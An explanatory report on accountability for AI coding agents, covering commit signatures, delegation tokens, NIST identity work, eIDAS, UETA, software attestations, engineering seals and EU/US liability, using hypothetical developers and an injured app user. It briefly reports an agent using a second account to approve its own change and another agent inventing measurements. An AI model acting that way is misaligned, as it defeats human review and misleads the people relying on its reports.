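3. It fetches the key called "key-2" from Ada's entry, gets the hash of the commit's tree from Git, and checks the signature against that hash.

If everything passes, the program reports the commit as "verified". An unsigned commit that names Ada is "claimed", and a commit without an Acted-By line is "anonymous".

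The program has checked Ada's signature but nothing from the agent. Morrison gives agents limited keys and says they can countersign, but none of his trailers can hold an agent's signature. Ada's signature doesn't protect the Executed-By line, because it covers the tree but not the commit message. Someone could replace "~myorg-coder.bot" with another agent's name, and her signature would still verify. Ada could make such a change detectable by also signing the commit in Git's ordinary way, which Morrison allows.

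Morrison chose the tree because routine operations such as rebasing give a commit a new identifier, and he wanted the signature to survive them. In April 2026, he proposed adding an optional Acted-By trailer to the kernel's guidance on coding assistants. When Kroah-Hartman asked how anyone would use it, Morrison replied that Git identifies people by their email addresses, which change when they switch employers. Kernel developer Konstantin Ryabitsev rejected the proposal "for now". He doubted that the signatures would survive operations such as rebasing and predicted that most would never validate in the kernel.

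His objection follows from the fact that a tree covers every file in the project. If a maintainer applies Ada's patch to a newer version in which someone else has edited a different file, the tree's hash changes and her signature fails. The August version of Morrison's draft still says that the hash is stable when a commit is rebased, which is true only if the rest of the project hasn't changed.

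### Had Ada authorised the agent?

Even a perfect verification doesn't show whether the agent had permission to act for Ada that morning. Morrison writes that a valid signature is no evidence that an authority existed, that the agent stayed within it, or that Ada hadn't already withdrawn it. He calls the result "recognition-grade rather than certainty-grade", meaning that it helps establish who is answerable for a commit but not what happened when someone made it. Evidence of permission has to come from a separate record, which his draft leaves to others.

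One candidate is a delegation token, a short signed message from the company's login service. Many online services already use OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another. A token for Ada's agent could look like this, with plain names in place of the usual codes:

```
{
  "iss": "myorg login service",
  "sub": "ada@myorg.com",
  "act": {"sub": "coding-agent, session 4821"},
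  "aud": "orders-api repository",
  "scope": "push to agent branches",
  "iat": "09:00",
  "exp": "10:00"
}
```

The "sub" line names the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and the "act" line names the agent. When the agent pushes its commit at 09:20, the hosting site checks the login service's signature, the time, the repository and the permission. If Ada cancelled the delegation at 09:15, the site can detect this only by querying the login service, because the token still looks valid until 10:00. The site would also have to store the token's details with the push so that Ben could find them six months later.

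Ben would then need to know whether Ada had the right to delegate this access. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority each time the agent tries to use it, against the same record that a company keeps for its employees. The company keeps successive versions of that record, so an investigator could in principle look up the rules that applied on the day of the commit. The proposal is mainly about business transactions, but a merge to the main line could follow the same pattern.

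A signed delegation doesn't show that Ada thought about it, since clicking "allow" can become as automatic as touching a hardware key. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it with attacks in which thieves send so many login requests that the victim eventually approves one.

### What NIST is working on

NIST wants to show companies how to manage agents' identities using mostly existing standards. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the industry how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They also asked how an agent could prove it is authorized to take a specific action, and how to bind its identity to a human's when a person's approval is required. Software development is one of the three uses they suggest testing.

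The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published a summary of the comments, but it is still deciding what the project should cover. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still had a request for comments in November. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, NIST's current term for AI.) Companies can already use guidance on protecting access tokens that NIST (2026) finalised in September, which should make token theft less common.

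Booth and colleagues limit the first stage to agents inside a company, which can control both the agents and the systems they use, and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. This limit makes the project manageable but excludes open-source maintainers, who receive changes from strangers' agents and can't issue those agents' keys or look up their owners. The results will therefore help Ada's employer before they help the framework she wants to contribute to.

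The technical standards are unsettled too. An IETF working group has taken up AIMS, a draft on managing agents' identities that combines existing standards. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares it with two independent proposals for authorising agents, both called AAuth.

### From the key to an owner

Suppose the shop has a complete record. Session 4821 made the commit under a valid one-hour delegation from Ada, and the new limit turned away customers on the busiest day of the year. The shop can revoke the agent's access, which prevents further damage. But the shop can't learn from the key why the agent chose ten tokens a second, or use it to compensate anyone. Revoking access is also a poor deterrent, because there is no reason to expect it to make the next session more careful.

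The record therefore has to lead to someone who can do these things. Otsuka and colleagues point out that agents have no legal personality, so their identity always derives from a person or an organisation. The law determines which of them pays, but it matters to an investigator which one the record names. Morrison's Acted-By line accepts either. If it names a company, the investigator can identify a party that may be able to pay, but not anyone who remembers the task.

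*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which binds an agent to a responsible human, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. At the shop, the owner and the delegator could be different people. Ada delegated the task and can explain what she wanted, while the head of the platform team owns the agent and can explain its tools and permissions. The owner should also have agreed to the role and be able to shut the agent down. Someone whose name was inserted automatically by software, like the owner in Kainan and Hershman's example of a fully autonomous job, may not meet either condition.

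An agent's owner is harder to find when agents delegate to other agents. Ada's agent might ask a second agent to write tests, and the second might ask a third to read the documentation of the clock library. Each agent should pass on no more access than it received, so the third might only be able to read files. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for checking such a chain from end to end. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), another survey, cites a formal proof that one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it. If the shop can't verify the second agent, it can't establish that the third was working for Ada, even if the third's signature is valid.

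Revoking access is also more complicated in a chain. If Ben's agent uses the same test writer as Ada's, shutting the test writer down because of a problem with Ada's agent would interrupt Ben's work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that can cut a single link, so the test writer keeps its access as long as somebody else's authorisation still reaches it. But a verified chain shows only that each agent had permission. If the second agent misunderstood the first, Ben will need the session logs as well as the delegations to find that out.

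The shop may also run fifty copies of one agent at once. If they share a key, the record can't show which copy made a commit, and revoking the key stops all fifty. Giving each copy its own short-lived certificate fixes both problems and limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. But by the time Ben investigates, the certificate will have expired and the copy will be gone, so the issuing service has to keep a lasting record of which copy held which certificate, what it was doing and for whom.

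Separate accounts don't show that separate parties agreed to a change. In a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent used a second account to endorse its own change, and a human maintainer refused it (AISI, *Incident Report*). A project can't rely on counting approvals unless it knows that its reviewers are distinct people.

An agent can also change while its name and key stay the same. If the platform team switches it to a new model, it may write quite different code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends that model developers announce significant changes. Companies that use the agents should then check and certify them again. The shop could tie each approval of an agent to a particular model version, so that the agent's credentials stop working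 after a switch until the owner approves the agent with the new model. The shop would still need to record the model version for each session, which is optional in Kainan and Hershman's format.

Recertification has limits, because even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. An owner who approves an agent accepts responsibility for behaviour she can't fully predict, which is a good reason to keep its permissions narrow.

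If Ada resigns and the shop closes her account, an agent that borrowed it stops working. That is safe, though it may break a nightly job that nobody knew depended on her. An agent with its own identity keeps running, but nobody reads its listed owner's mailbox any more. The Singapore report says that companies need a clear policy for agents that outlive the session in which someone authorised them. The credentials could expire, pass to another person or require fresh authorisation.

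Expiry seems the best default because it forces a current employee to decide whether the agent should continue. Automatically transferring the agent to Ada's manager avoids an interruption but may give it an owner who has never heard of it. Whichever policy the shop chooses, it should keep Ada's name on the work she authorised and add the new owner separately, because Ben may need to ask her about the old decision and will need someone still at the company to change the limit.

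The shop also has to keep Ada's old public key, or nobody will be able to check the commits she signed. Morrison recommends leaving old keys in the directory and recording whether the owner replaced them as a routine precaution or because they were stolen. If Ada's key was stolen, commits signed with it will still pass the mathematical check, so the verifying program should warn Ben that they are all suspect.

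## Legal signatures and official attestations

A verified key can lead Ben to a name, but the law determines whom a signature binds. An agent can produce a signature under European or American law, but the signature will belong to a person or organisation, because both bodies of law recognise only these as signers.

### Signatures and seals in the EU

The European Union regulates electronic signatures under *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS. Only a natural person (a human being) can make an electronic signature. A legal person, such as a company, makes an electronic seal instead. Both can use the same mathematics, but a seal's certificate links the seal to a legal person and confirms that person's name, according to *Certificate for electronic seal*, a definition published by ERA, the EU's railway agency.

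A seal is evidence of where data came from and that nobody has altered it since. The strongest kind, a qualified seal, requires an approved certificate provider and a certified signing device. Under the current rule, given in Better Regulation's *Article 35 Legal effects of electronic seals*, courts presume that data with a qualified seal is intact and that its stated origin is correct, so anyone who disputes either point has to disprove it. The preamble to eIDAS mentions software code as something a company might seal. Cryptomathic, which sells signing products, gives the example of an accounting system that issues and seals invoices automatically.

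If the shop lets an agent run its sealing tool, the release has the shop's seal. The presumption covers only origin and integrity, so a sealed release with a broken rate limiter is genuinely the shop's release.

Ada's personal signature is harder to hand over. For an "advanced" signature, the grade below qualified, eIDAS requires a high level of confidence that the signer can keep sole control of the signing key. The matching rule for seals requires the company to control the key but omits the word "sole", which makes sense because several employees or systems may use it. If an agent can sign with Ada's key while she is away, she will struggle to show that she alone controls it. An ordinary Git signature isn't qualified, so a court would weigh it like any other evidence.

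### Electronic agents in American law

American lawmakers dealt with machines that sign a quarter of a century ago. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for the states, wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 1999, and nearly every state has adopted it. Congress passed a similar federal law, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000.

UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing each step. The drafters had in mind a carmaker's computer that orders parts when stocks run low. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing, and the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* contains this rule in the same words. The drafters explain in their commentary that the intention to make a contract comes from how people programmed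 and used the machines. E-SIGN, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2023), also protects such contracts if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

The commentary calls an electronic agent a tool and says that whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results, because a tool has no will of its own. A signature made through the tool counts as the act of the person or company using it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws added this rule partly so that nobody would attribute a signature to the machine. It also foresaw that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. A coding agent fits that description much better than the carmaker's ordering system. I still expect courts to look first to whoever deployed it, because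 otherwise the customer might have no one to hold to the contract.

Suppose the shop's agent builds and signs version 2.4.0 of its order software. The likely result depends partly on the key:

| Key the agent uses | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's release key | The shop's seal | Attributable to the shop |
| Ada's personal key | Ada's signature in name, though she could dispute having made it | Attributable to Ada, or to the shop if she was acting for it |
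| A key issued to the agent | No signature or seal of the agent's own, but evidence of who ran it | Attributable to whoever deployed the agent |

However, the signature may not be a legal signature. UETA requires an intention to sign, and according to its commentary, someone may use a private key "solely as an access device". A release workflow that signs files only so that customers can detect tampering is arguably similar. UETA also applies only to transactions between two or more parties. The agent's signature is part of a transaction if a customer's contract requires a signed delivery, but if the shop publishes a free library, that may be a one-sided act outside the law's scope. UETA doesn't give cryptographic signatures any presumption of validity, so the customer would have to prove whose act it was.

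Contract law can work this way without anyone at the shop having read the release, because a customer mainly needs to know whom to hold to the contract. Sworn and notarised statements require more. E-SIGN lets a notary sign electronically but doesn't remove her other duties. In an example from UETA's commentary, the notary must still be in the room with the buyer and confirm the buyer's identity. An agent could attach her signature to the document but couldn't do the witnessing for her.

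### The American software form

From 2022, US federal policy required agencies to get a statement about secure development from a software company before using its product. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, released the final form for this statement in March 2024 with its *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024). The company's chief executive must sign the form or name a designee. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* notes that the designee must be an employee with authority to bind the corporation. An AI agent therefore cannot sign the form, though it could fill in the rest.

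The signer attests that, "to the best of my knowledge", the company consistently follows certain practices. The main ones are:

- It develops and builds the software in secure environments, with separate systems, multi-factor authentication, encrypted credentials, and regular audits of who and what has access.
- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy.
- It keeps provenance for its own code and for outside components "to the greatest extent feasible".
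- It checks for vulnerabilities before each release and runs a programme through which outsiders can report them.

Nobody certifies that the software is secure, or that a person wrote or read it. A company whose agents write and approve all its code could still sign truthfully if its systems and records were in order. Borrowed logins would make that harder. At Bashi AI, for example, agents and their supervisor shared an account, so an executive might have had trouble vouching for the access audits.

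One form can cover a whole company, including future versions of its software, until the company notifies the agencies that its practices have changed. CISA estimates that the form takes three hours and 20 minutes to complete. A company that merged 200 changes a day would add about 50,000 changes under the same signature in a year of 250 working days. No chief executive could know all of those changes, so the signature can only attest to the company's process. Instead of signing, a company can attach an assessment from an approved outside auditor.

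A deliberate lie on the form is a crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Statements or entries generally*, anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement to the federal government faces a fine or, in most cases, up to five years in prison. An executive who honestly relied on her managers' reports would be hard to convict.

Companies are more likely to pay under the False Claims Act, a civil law against false claims for government money. It covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lies, so an executive who never asked what the agents could access might expose her company to liability. The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes a 2025 settlement with a maker of gene-sequencing machines. The government alleged that Illumina had falsely claimed that its software followed cybersecurity standards, but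 there was no finding of liability. A former director had brought the case and received $1.9 million of the settlement.

A smaller case shows why a self-assessment needs checking. According to the government's account in the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026), a Navy contractor gave its own cybersecurity a perfect score of 110, but auditors later gave it a negative score. Neither settlement concerned the CISA form or AI, but both involved a company's statements about its own security.

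The form is no longer compulsory across the government. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), issued on 23 January 2026 as memorandum M-26-05, withdrew the two memoranda that had required it. Russell Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. His memorandum makes each agency's head ultimately responsible for the security of what runs on the agency's network.

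Agencies may still use the form, and they may require a software bill of materials, which is a list of a product's components. They must still keep a complete inventory of their software. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Covington, describes it as uncertain whether and how quickly agencies will develop their own processes. A vendor could therefore face this form at one agency, a different one at another and none at a third. The penalties for false statements haven't changed. M-26-05 doesn't settle what happens to forms that companies have already signed, which were supposed to cover future versions of their software.

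Vought has a point that a signature attesting to process can become mere paperwork, as LOGZONE's alleged score illustrates. But a named executive who risks prosecution has a reason to ask questions before signing, and an agency that drops the form will need another way to get someone at the company to ask them.

### The EU declaration of conformity

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, will require companies to sign a broader statement. They will need a declaration of conformity for almost every hardware or software product with a digital connection that they sell in the EU. The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

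The shop doesn't sell its website, so the website alone wouldn't need a declaration. But if the shop also sold other stores an order terminal that works by sending requests to POST /api/orders, the terminal's declaration would cover the rate limiter. The act treats remote processing as part of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer is responsible for it.

The declaration identifies the product and states that it conforms to the relevant EU law and that the manufacturer issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility". Someone signs for the manufacturer, giving their name and job title. The law requires, among other things, that the product have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale and that its essential functions be protected against attacks that flood it with requests. An agent's mistake in the token bucket could therefore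 make the declaration false.

The American executive vouches, to the best of her knowledge, for how the company works, while the European manufacturer vouches for the product itself, without that qualifier. By drawing up the declaration, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's compliance, whether Ada or an agent wrote the code. This is probably the clearest legal answer to AI authorship so far, but it doesn't ensure that the signer knows anything about the product.

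The manufacturer must keep evidence to support the declaration, including a risk assessment and test reports. It can assess most products itself, but some riskier types, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor. An agent could write most of the paperwork, and the act doesn't specify how much of it the signer must read. Fines for failing the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine for giving misleading information to the authorities can reach €5 million or 1%. The act imposes these fines on the company rather than on the employee who signed.

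### The engineer's seal

The law on professional engineers specifies what a signer must have done before signing, which neither the American form nor the EU declaration does. In the United States, a licensed engineer can seal the final plans for a bridge or a building even if assistants drew most of them, but only if she was in "responsible charge" of the work. The model law from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which the state licensing boards belong to, defines this as "direct control and personal supervision".

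Florida can discipline an engineer for putting her seal, name or digital signature on final documents that she neither prepared nor had prepared "under his or her responsible supervision, direction, or control". Under the state board's test, she must also be able to answer questions about a project's decisions in enough detail to show that she made them and knew enough to do so.

The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that an engineer must take part from conception to completion, so reading the plans at the end isn't enough. Its ethics board considered a hypothetical engineer who used AI to draft plans and gave them only a high-level review. The board found that he had failed to keep responsible charge, though it didn't object to his use of AI.

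The best-known disciplinary case followed the collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in July 1981, which killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the ceiling on the same rods. After a change during fabrication, the lower walkway hung from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm returned the fabricator's drawings with its review stamp, although nobody there had calculated whether the connections would hold.

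Jack Gillum had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan had managed the project under him. They argued that engineers customarily left the design of such connections to the fabricator. Missouri revoked both men's licences anyway, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Gillum ran a firm with real supervision, unlike an engineer who sells his stamp to strangers. The rules allowed him to delegate the work, but his seal still made him answerable for it.

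Under a similar rule, Ada could let an agent write every line of the rate limiter. But she would have to make or approve the important decisions during the work, such as the refill rate of ten tokens a second, and be able to explain them to another engineer. Ben, who sees only the finished change, wouldn't be in responsible charge however carefully he read it. Florida lets an engineer take over plans that someone else has sealed, but they must be able to show that they have recreated the work, including the calculations. Ben would similarly have to work out the limit himself from the shop's traffic and compare it with the agent's.

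The comparison with code fails in several ways. Ada has no licence to lose, so an employer can dismiss her, but no board can stop her from writing software elsewhere. The national council offered a licensing exam in software engineering but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in about six years.

An engineer also seals a finished set of plans, while software may change hundreds of times a day after its first release. Sealing each release would be more practical than sealing each commit, but the engineer would still have to follow the decisions made between releases. She can also use a published building code to compare a beam's load with its strength, but no such code gives the right request limit for an online shop. One advantage of software is that Ada can flood a test copy of the service with requests before any customer depends on it, while engineers can't repeatedly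 collapse a hotel walkway to learn when it fails.

Supervision that works for a trusted junior engineer may be too light for an AI agent. A junior engineer who doubts a calculation can tell her supervisor, and she will probably remember the doubt a year later. An agent may also flag a problem, but the one at Idaho National Laboratory made up measurements without expressing any doubt.

Not all engineering work needs a seal. Many states exempt engineers who design a manufacturer's products in-house, so much of the design work behind cars and household appliances never gets one. The public relies instead on the company's own tests and certification, much as it will for software under the Cyber Resilience Act.

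## Liability when AI-written software causes harm

A company's tests can miss a dangerous error, and anyone it hurts will want compensation. Suppose Ada and Ben have left the shop for a small medical software firm that makes a calculator for suggesting insulin doses. A larger company (the seller) builds the calculator into a phone app for people with diabetes and sells the app under its own brand from March 2027.

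In May, Ada asks a coding agent to make the calculator work for people who travel. The agent uses an open-source library, maintained by a volunteer, to convert between time zones. Ada looks over the change, Ben approves it, the tests pass, and the seller ships it as an update.

The calculator should reduce each suggested dose to allow for insulin still working in the user's body. After the update, it ignores that insulin if the phone has changed time zone since the last dose. Nobody noticed, because every test ran in a single time zone. In June, a user called Clara flies from Lisbon to Madrid. An hour after taking six units of insulin, she checks the app, which suggests another six. She takes them, her blood sugar drops, and she faints and breaks her wrist.

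Clara might sue Ada or Ben, their employer, the seller, the volunteer, or the AI company that supplied the agent. If a similar error in a payment app had paid her €900 rent twice, she would have much weaker rights under EU product law.

### Strict liability in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have to write it into national law by the same date. An app already on sale remains under the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software. An update can bring the app under the new rules if it is a substantial modification, for instance if it changes the app's purpose and adds a risk the manufacturer hadn't foreseen.

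The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's phone or on the seller's servers. Liability is strict, so claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless. They have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public can expect in foreseeable use, which for a phone app surely includes use while traveling. The seller couldn't make the calculator safe just by warning users that its suggestions might be wrong.

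This definition doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code. Clara doesn't have to find out that an agent was involved, and the seller gains nothing by proving that one was.

The seller's defences are weak here. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, as this one did. The directive removes that defence for software updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer can also argue that, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect. That standard is objective, so it doesn't matter that nobody at the firm thought of time zones or that agents make unpredictable mistakes. A single test that changed the time zone would have exposed the error.

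### Proving the defect

Clara can't inspect the seller's code, so the directive helps her obtain evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as screenshots of two full doses suggested an hour apart, the court must order the seller to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. That could include the commit, Ben's approval and any logs of the agent's session. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the seller to present technical material in an understandable form. The seller can ask for evidence too, such as Clara's record of her doses.

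The court will presume that the app was defective in any of these cases:

- The seller fails to disclose the evidence.
- Clara shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- Clara shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm.

A calculator that leaves out a dose taken an hour earlier might well count as an obvious malfunction. If so, Clara wouldn't need evidence about the agent. Once she establishes the defect, the court will presume that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Fainting after a double dose of insulin probably is typical.

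If technical complexity would still make proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The preamble's example is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The seller can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A company that records its agents' sessions will have more to disclose than one that doesn't. If Ada told the agent to skip the time-zone tests, a saved transcript would help Clara prove her case. According to the preamble, a product that lacks legally required logging should be presumed defective, but this applies to logs of the product's operation, not its development. If there is no record of the session, the rule on excessive difficulty may help Clara, though less directly.

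### Dividing the bill in Europe

The seller is liable as the app's manufacturer. Even if it had bought the whole app from someone else, putting its brand on the app would have made it a manufacturer in law. Ada's employer is liable too, as the manufacturer of a defective component. Clara can claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies can then argue about how to split it.

The employer might avoid liability if the seller's design or instructions caused the defect, for example because the seller told it to rely on the phone's local time. A small software firm can also get the seller to agree in advance not to recover the money from it, but Clara can still claim against the firm. Neither company can use its terms of service to limit what it owes her under the directive.

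A "manufacturer" can be a natural person who develops a product, so the term could cover Ada, but she has a defence because she didn't place the calculator on the market. A freelancer who sold her own app wouldn't have that defence.

Clara would find it harder to claim from the AI company. The agent is software and therefore a product, but it isn't a component of the app, because no part of it runs on her phone or connects to it. She would have to show that the agent was itself unsafe and that this caused her injury. The AI company could reply that coding agents are known to make mistakes and that its customers are supposed to check their work. The directive also treats mere source code as information rather than a product. Clara has little reason to attempt this claim unless the other two companies are bankrupt.

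The volunteer has the clearest protection. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and contributing to such software doesn't count as putting it on the market. If the fault lay in the time-zone library, the seller would be liable because it built the library into a commercial product. That seems fair, since the seller earns money from the app and could have tested the library. The volunteer could lose this protection by charging for the library or by requiring users' personal data for purposes such as advertising.

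### When the user only loses money

The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Clara's loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Treatment for her wrist, and wages lost while it heals | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | If national law allows it |
| A phone that breaks in her fall, which she uses at work and at home | Yes |
| A laptop that breaks in her fall, which she uses only for work | No |
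| Personal files that a faulty app permanently deletes | Yes |
| €900 that a faulty payment app sends twice, and the overdraft fee | No |

Lawyers call the last item pure economic loss. Clara might recover the €900 another way, because EU payment law generally requires providers to refund payments their customers did not authorise. She could also have a claim under her contract or national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive also makes companies that sell AI agents under their own brand liable for injuries but not for lost money. It reports that JPMorgan makes the customer bear losses caused by its agent.

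The Cyber Resilience Act is meant to prevent some defects before they cause a loss. The seller of a payment app will have to sign the act's declaration of conformity. The act requires manufacturers to assess a product's security risks, check the outside components they use, and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. As adopted, it also required them to give an early warning of any actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. This reporting duty was set to start on 11 September 2026, 15 months before the act's main duties.

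The act doesn't cover products that fall under the EU's rules for medical devices, so it covers the payment app but probably not the insulin calculator. It also places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations that provide sustained support for open-source projects intended for commercial use. Authorities can't fine these stewards for breaking the act.

The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't entitle Clara to compensation, but a company's breach of the Act could help her claim under the Product Liability Directive. If the company ignored a required security measure and a hacker used the gap to injure her, the court could presume that the product was defective. The hacker's involvement wouldn't reduce what the company owed her, but the company could owe her less if she had negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

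The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did, which might have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability. Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that the European Parliament's socialists and greens called for a new law in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act was enough. The greens want the new law to cover AI development and testing as well as finished products. According to Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), recent incidents caused by agents before commercial release intensified the debate over who is responsible.

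### Negligence in the United States

If Clara were injured in California, she would probably start with a negligence claim. Under the state's general rule, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. Clara would have to show that somebody should have taken more care and that doing so would have prevented her fall.

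Clara's best argument might be that a careful firm would test a travel feature in more than one time zone. Under a long-established rule, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Ada and Ben could also be personally liable, but she has little reason to pursue them if their employer can pay. California generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur doing their jobs.

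The agent isn't an employee, and a program can't be negligent in law, so Clara has to identify a person or company that was careless. She could blame Ada for looking at the change too quickly, Ben for approving it, or managers for giving reviewers so many changes that nobody had time to read them.

If the firm had tested the calculator thoroughly and Ben had reviewed it carefully, a court applying negligence law might find that everyone took reasonable care and award Clara nothing, even though the app was just as dangerous. Strict liability largely rules out that result.

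The general kind of harm in Clara's case was foreseeable, though the firm might add that nobody could have predicted the agent's mistake. The exact error was perhaps unpredictable, but any competent developer knows that date and time code often goes wrong. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, challenges the idea that AI's unpredictability breaks the legal chain of causation.

American states also have strict liability for defective products, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed. That case was about a chatbot's conversations with its user, and courts don't seem to have decided yet who pays when code written by an agent injures someone.

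The app's terms might also limit Clara's claim. Software companies commonly disclaim warranties and cap the damages they will pay. American courts often enforce such terms between businesses, but they are less willing to do so when a consumer is physically injured. If Clara had fainted while driving and hit a cyclist, the terms normally wouldn't bind him, because he never agreed to them.

These limits matter more in the payment case. In many states, people generally can't sue for negligence over purely financial losses, so Clara would depend on her contract, her bank or consumer protection law. The volunteer's open-source licence almost certainly disclaims all warranties as well. An injured stranger could still try to sue the volunteer for negligence, but he would have to show that someone who gave code away owed him a duty of care, and the volunteer probably couldn't pay much.

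### California's bar on blaming the AI

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule is in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by Assembly Bill 316. It has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

If Clara alleges that the agent caused her injury, Ada's employer can't avoid liability by saying that the agent wrote the faulty line on its own. That restriction might not apply to the seller if it never used the agent, but the seller would still need a better defense than blaming its supplier's AI.

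The law removes a defence without creating a new right to compensation. Clara still has to prove negligence or another recognised claim. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also present evidence that somebody else was partly at fault. The employer could therefore blame the seller for failing to test the update, or the AI company for selling a poor agent.

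Blaming the AI was never a very promising defence. In 2024, after Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, calls AB 316 a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law is simple and should spare claimants some argument, but it probably won't change the outcome of many cases about agent-written code.

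### Bills in Congress

*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) notes that claims under existing law remain one of the main ways to get compensation in the near term. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but Stanciuc reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) that experts doubt whether existing US law covers agents that go rogue. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026), Eastland expects conflicts over who should pay.

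Members of Congress have offered several answers. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Latest reported status | Who would be liable | Would it help Clara? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Bill in the Senate | Mainly developers of defective AI systems | Perhaps, if she could show that the agent was defective |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Developers and deployers that fail to prevent foreseeable harm | Perhaps, against the AI company or Ada's employer |
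| Senate negotiators' draft | Draft, September 2026 | AI companies that breach a duty of care | Unclear, and it might displace AB 316 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced, October 2026 | Developers and operators of agents that hack | No |
| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Developers whose agents harm third parties | Perhaps |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Developers whose models take unintended actions against third parties | Doubtful |

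The AI LEAD Act comes closest to European product law. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would let individuals, as well as federal and state attorneys general, sue over defective designs and missing warnings. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* reports that a claimant alleging a defective design would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible. Clara might struggle to show that for a coding agent.

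The Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on companies that develop or deploy AI, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The act would let states offer more protection, but the September draft would override state AI laws, as Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

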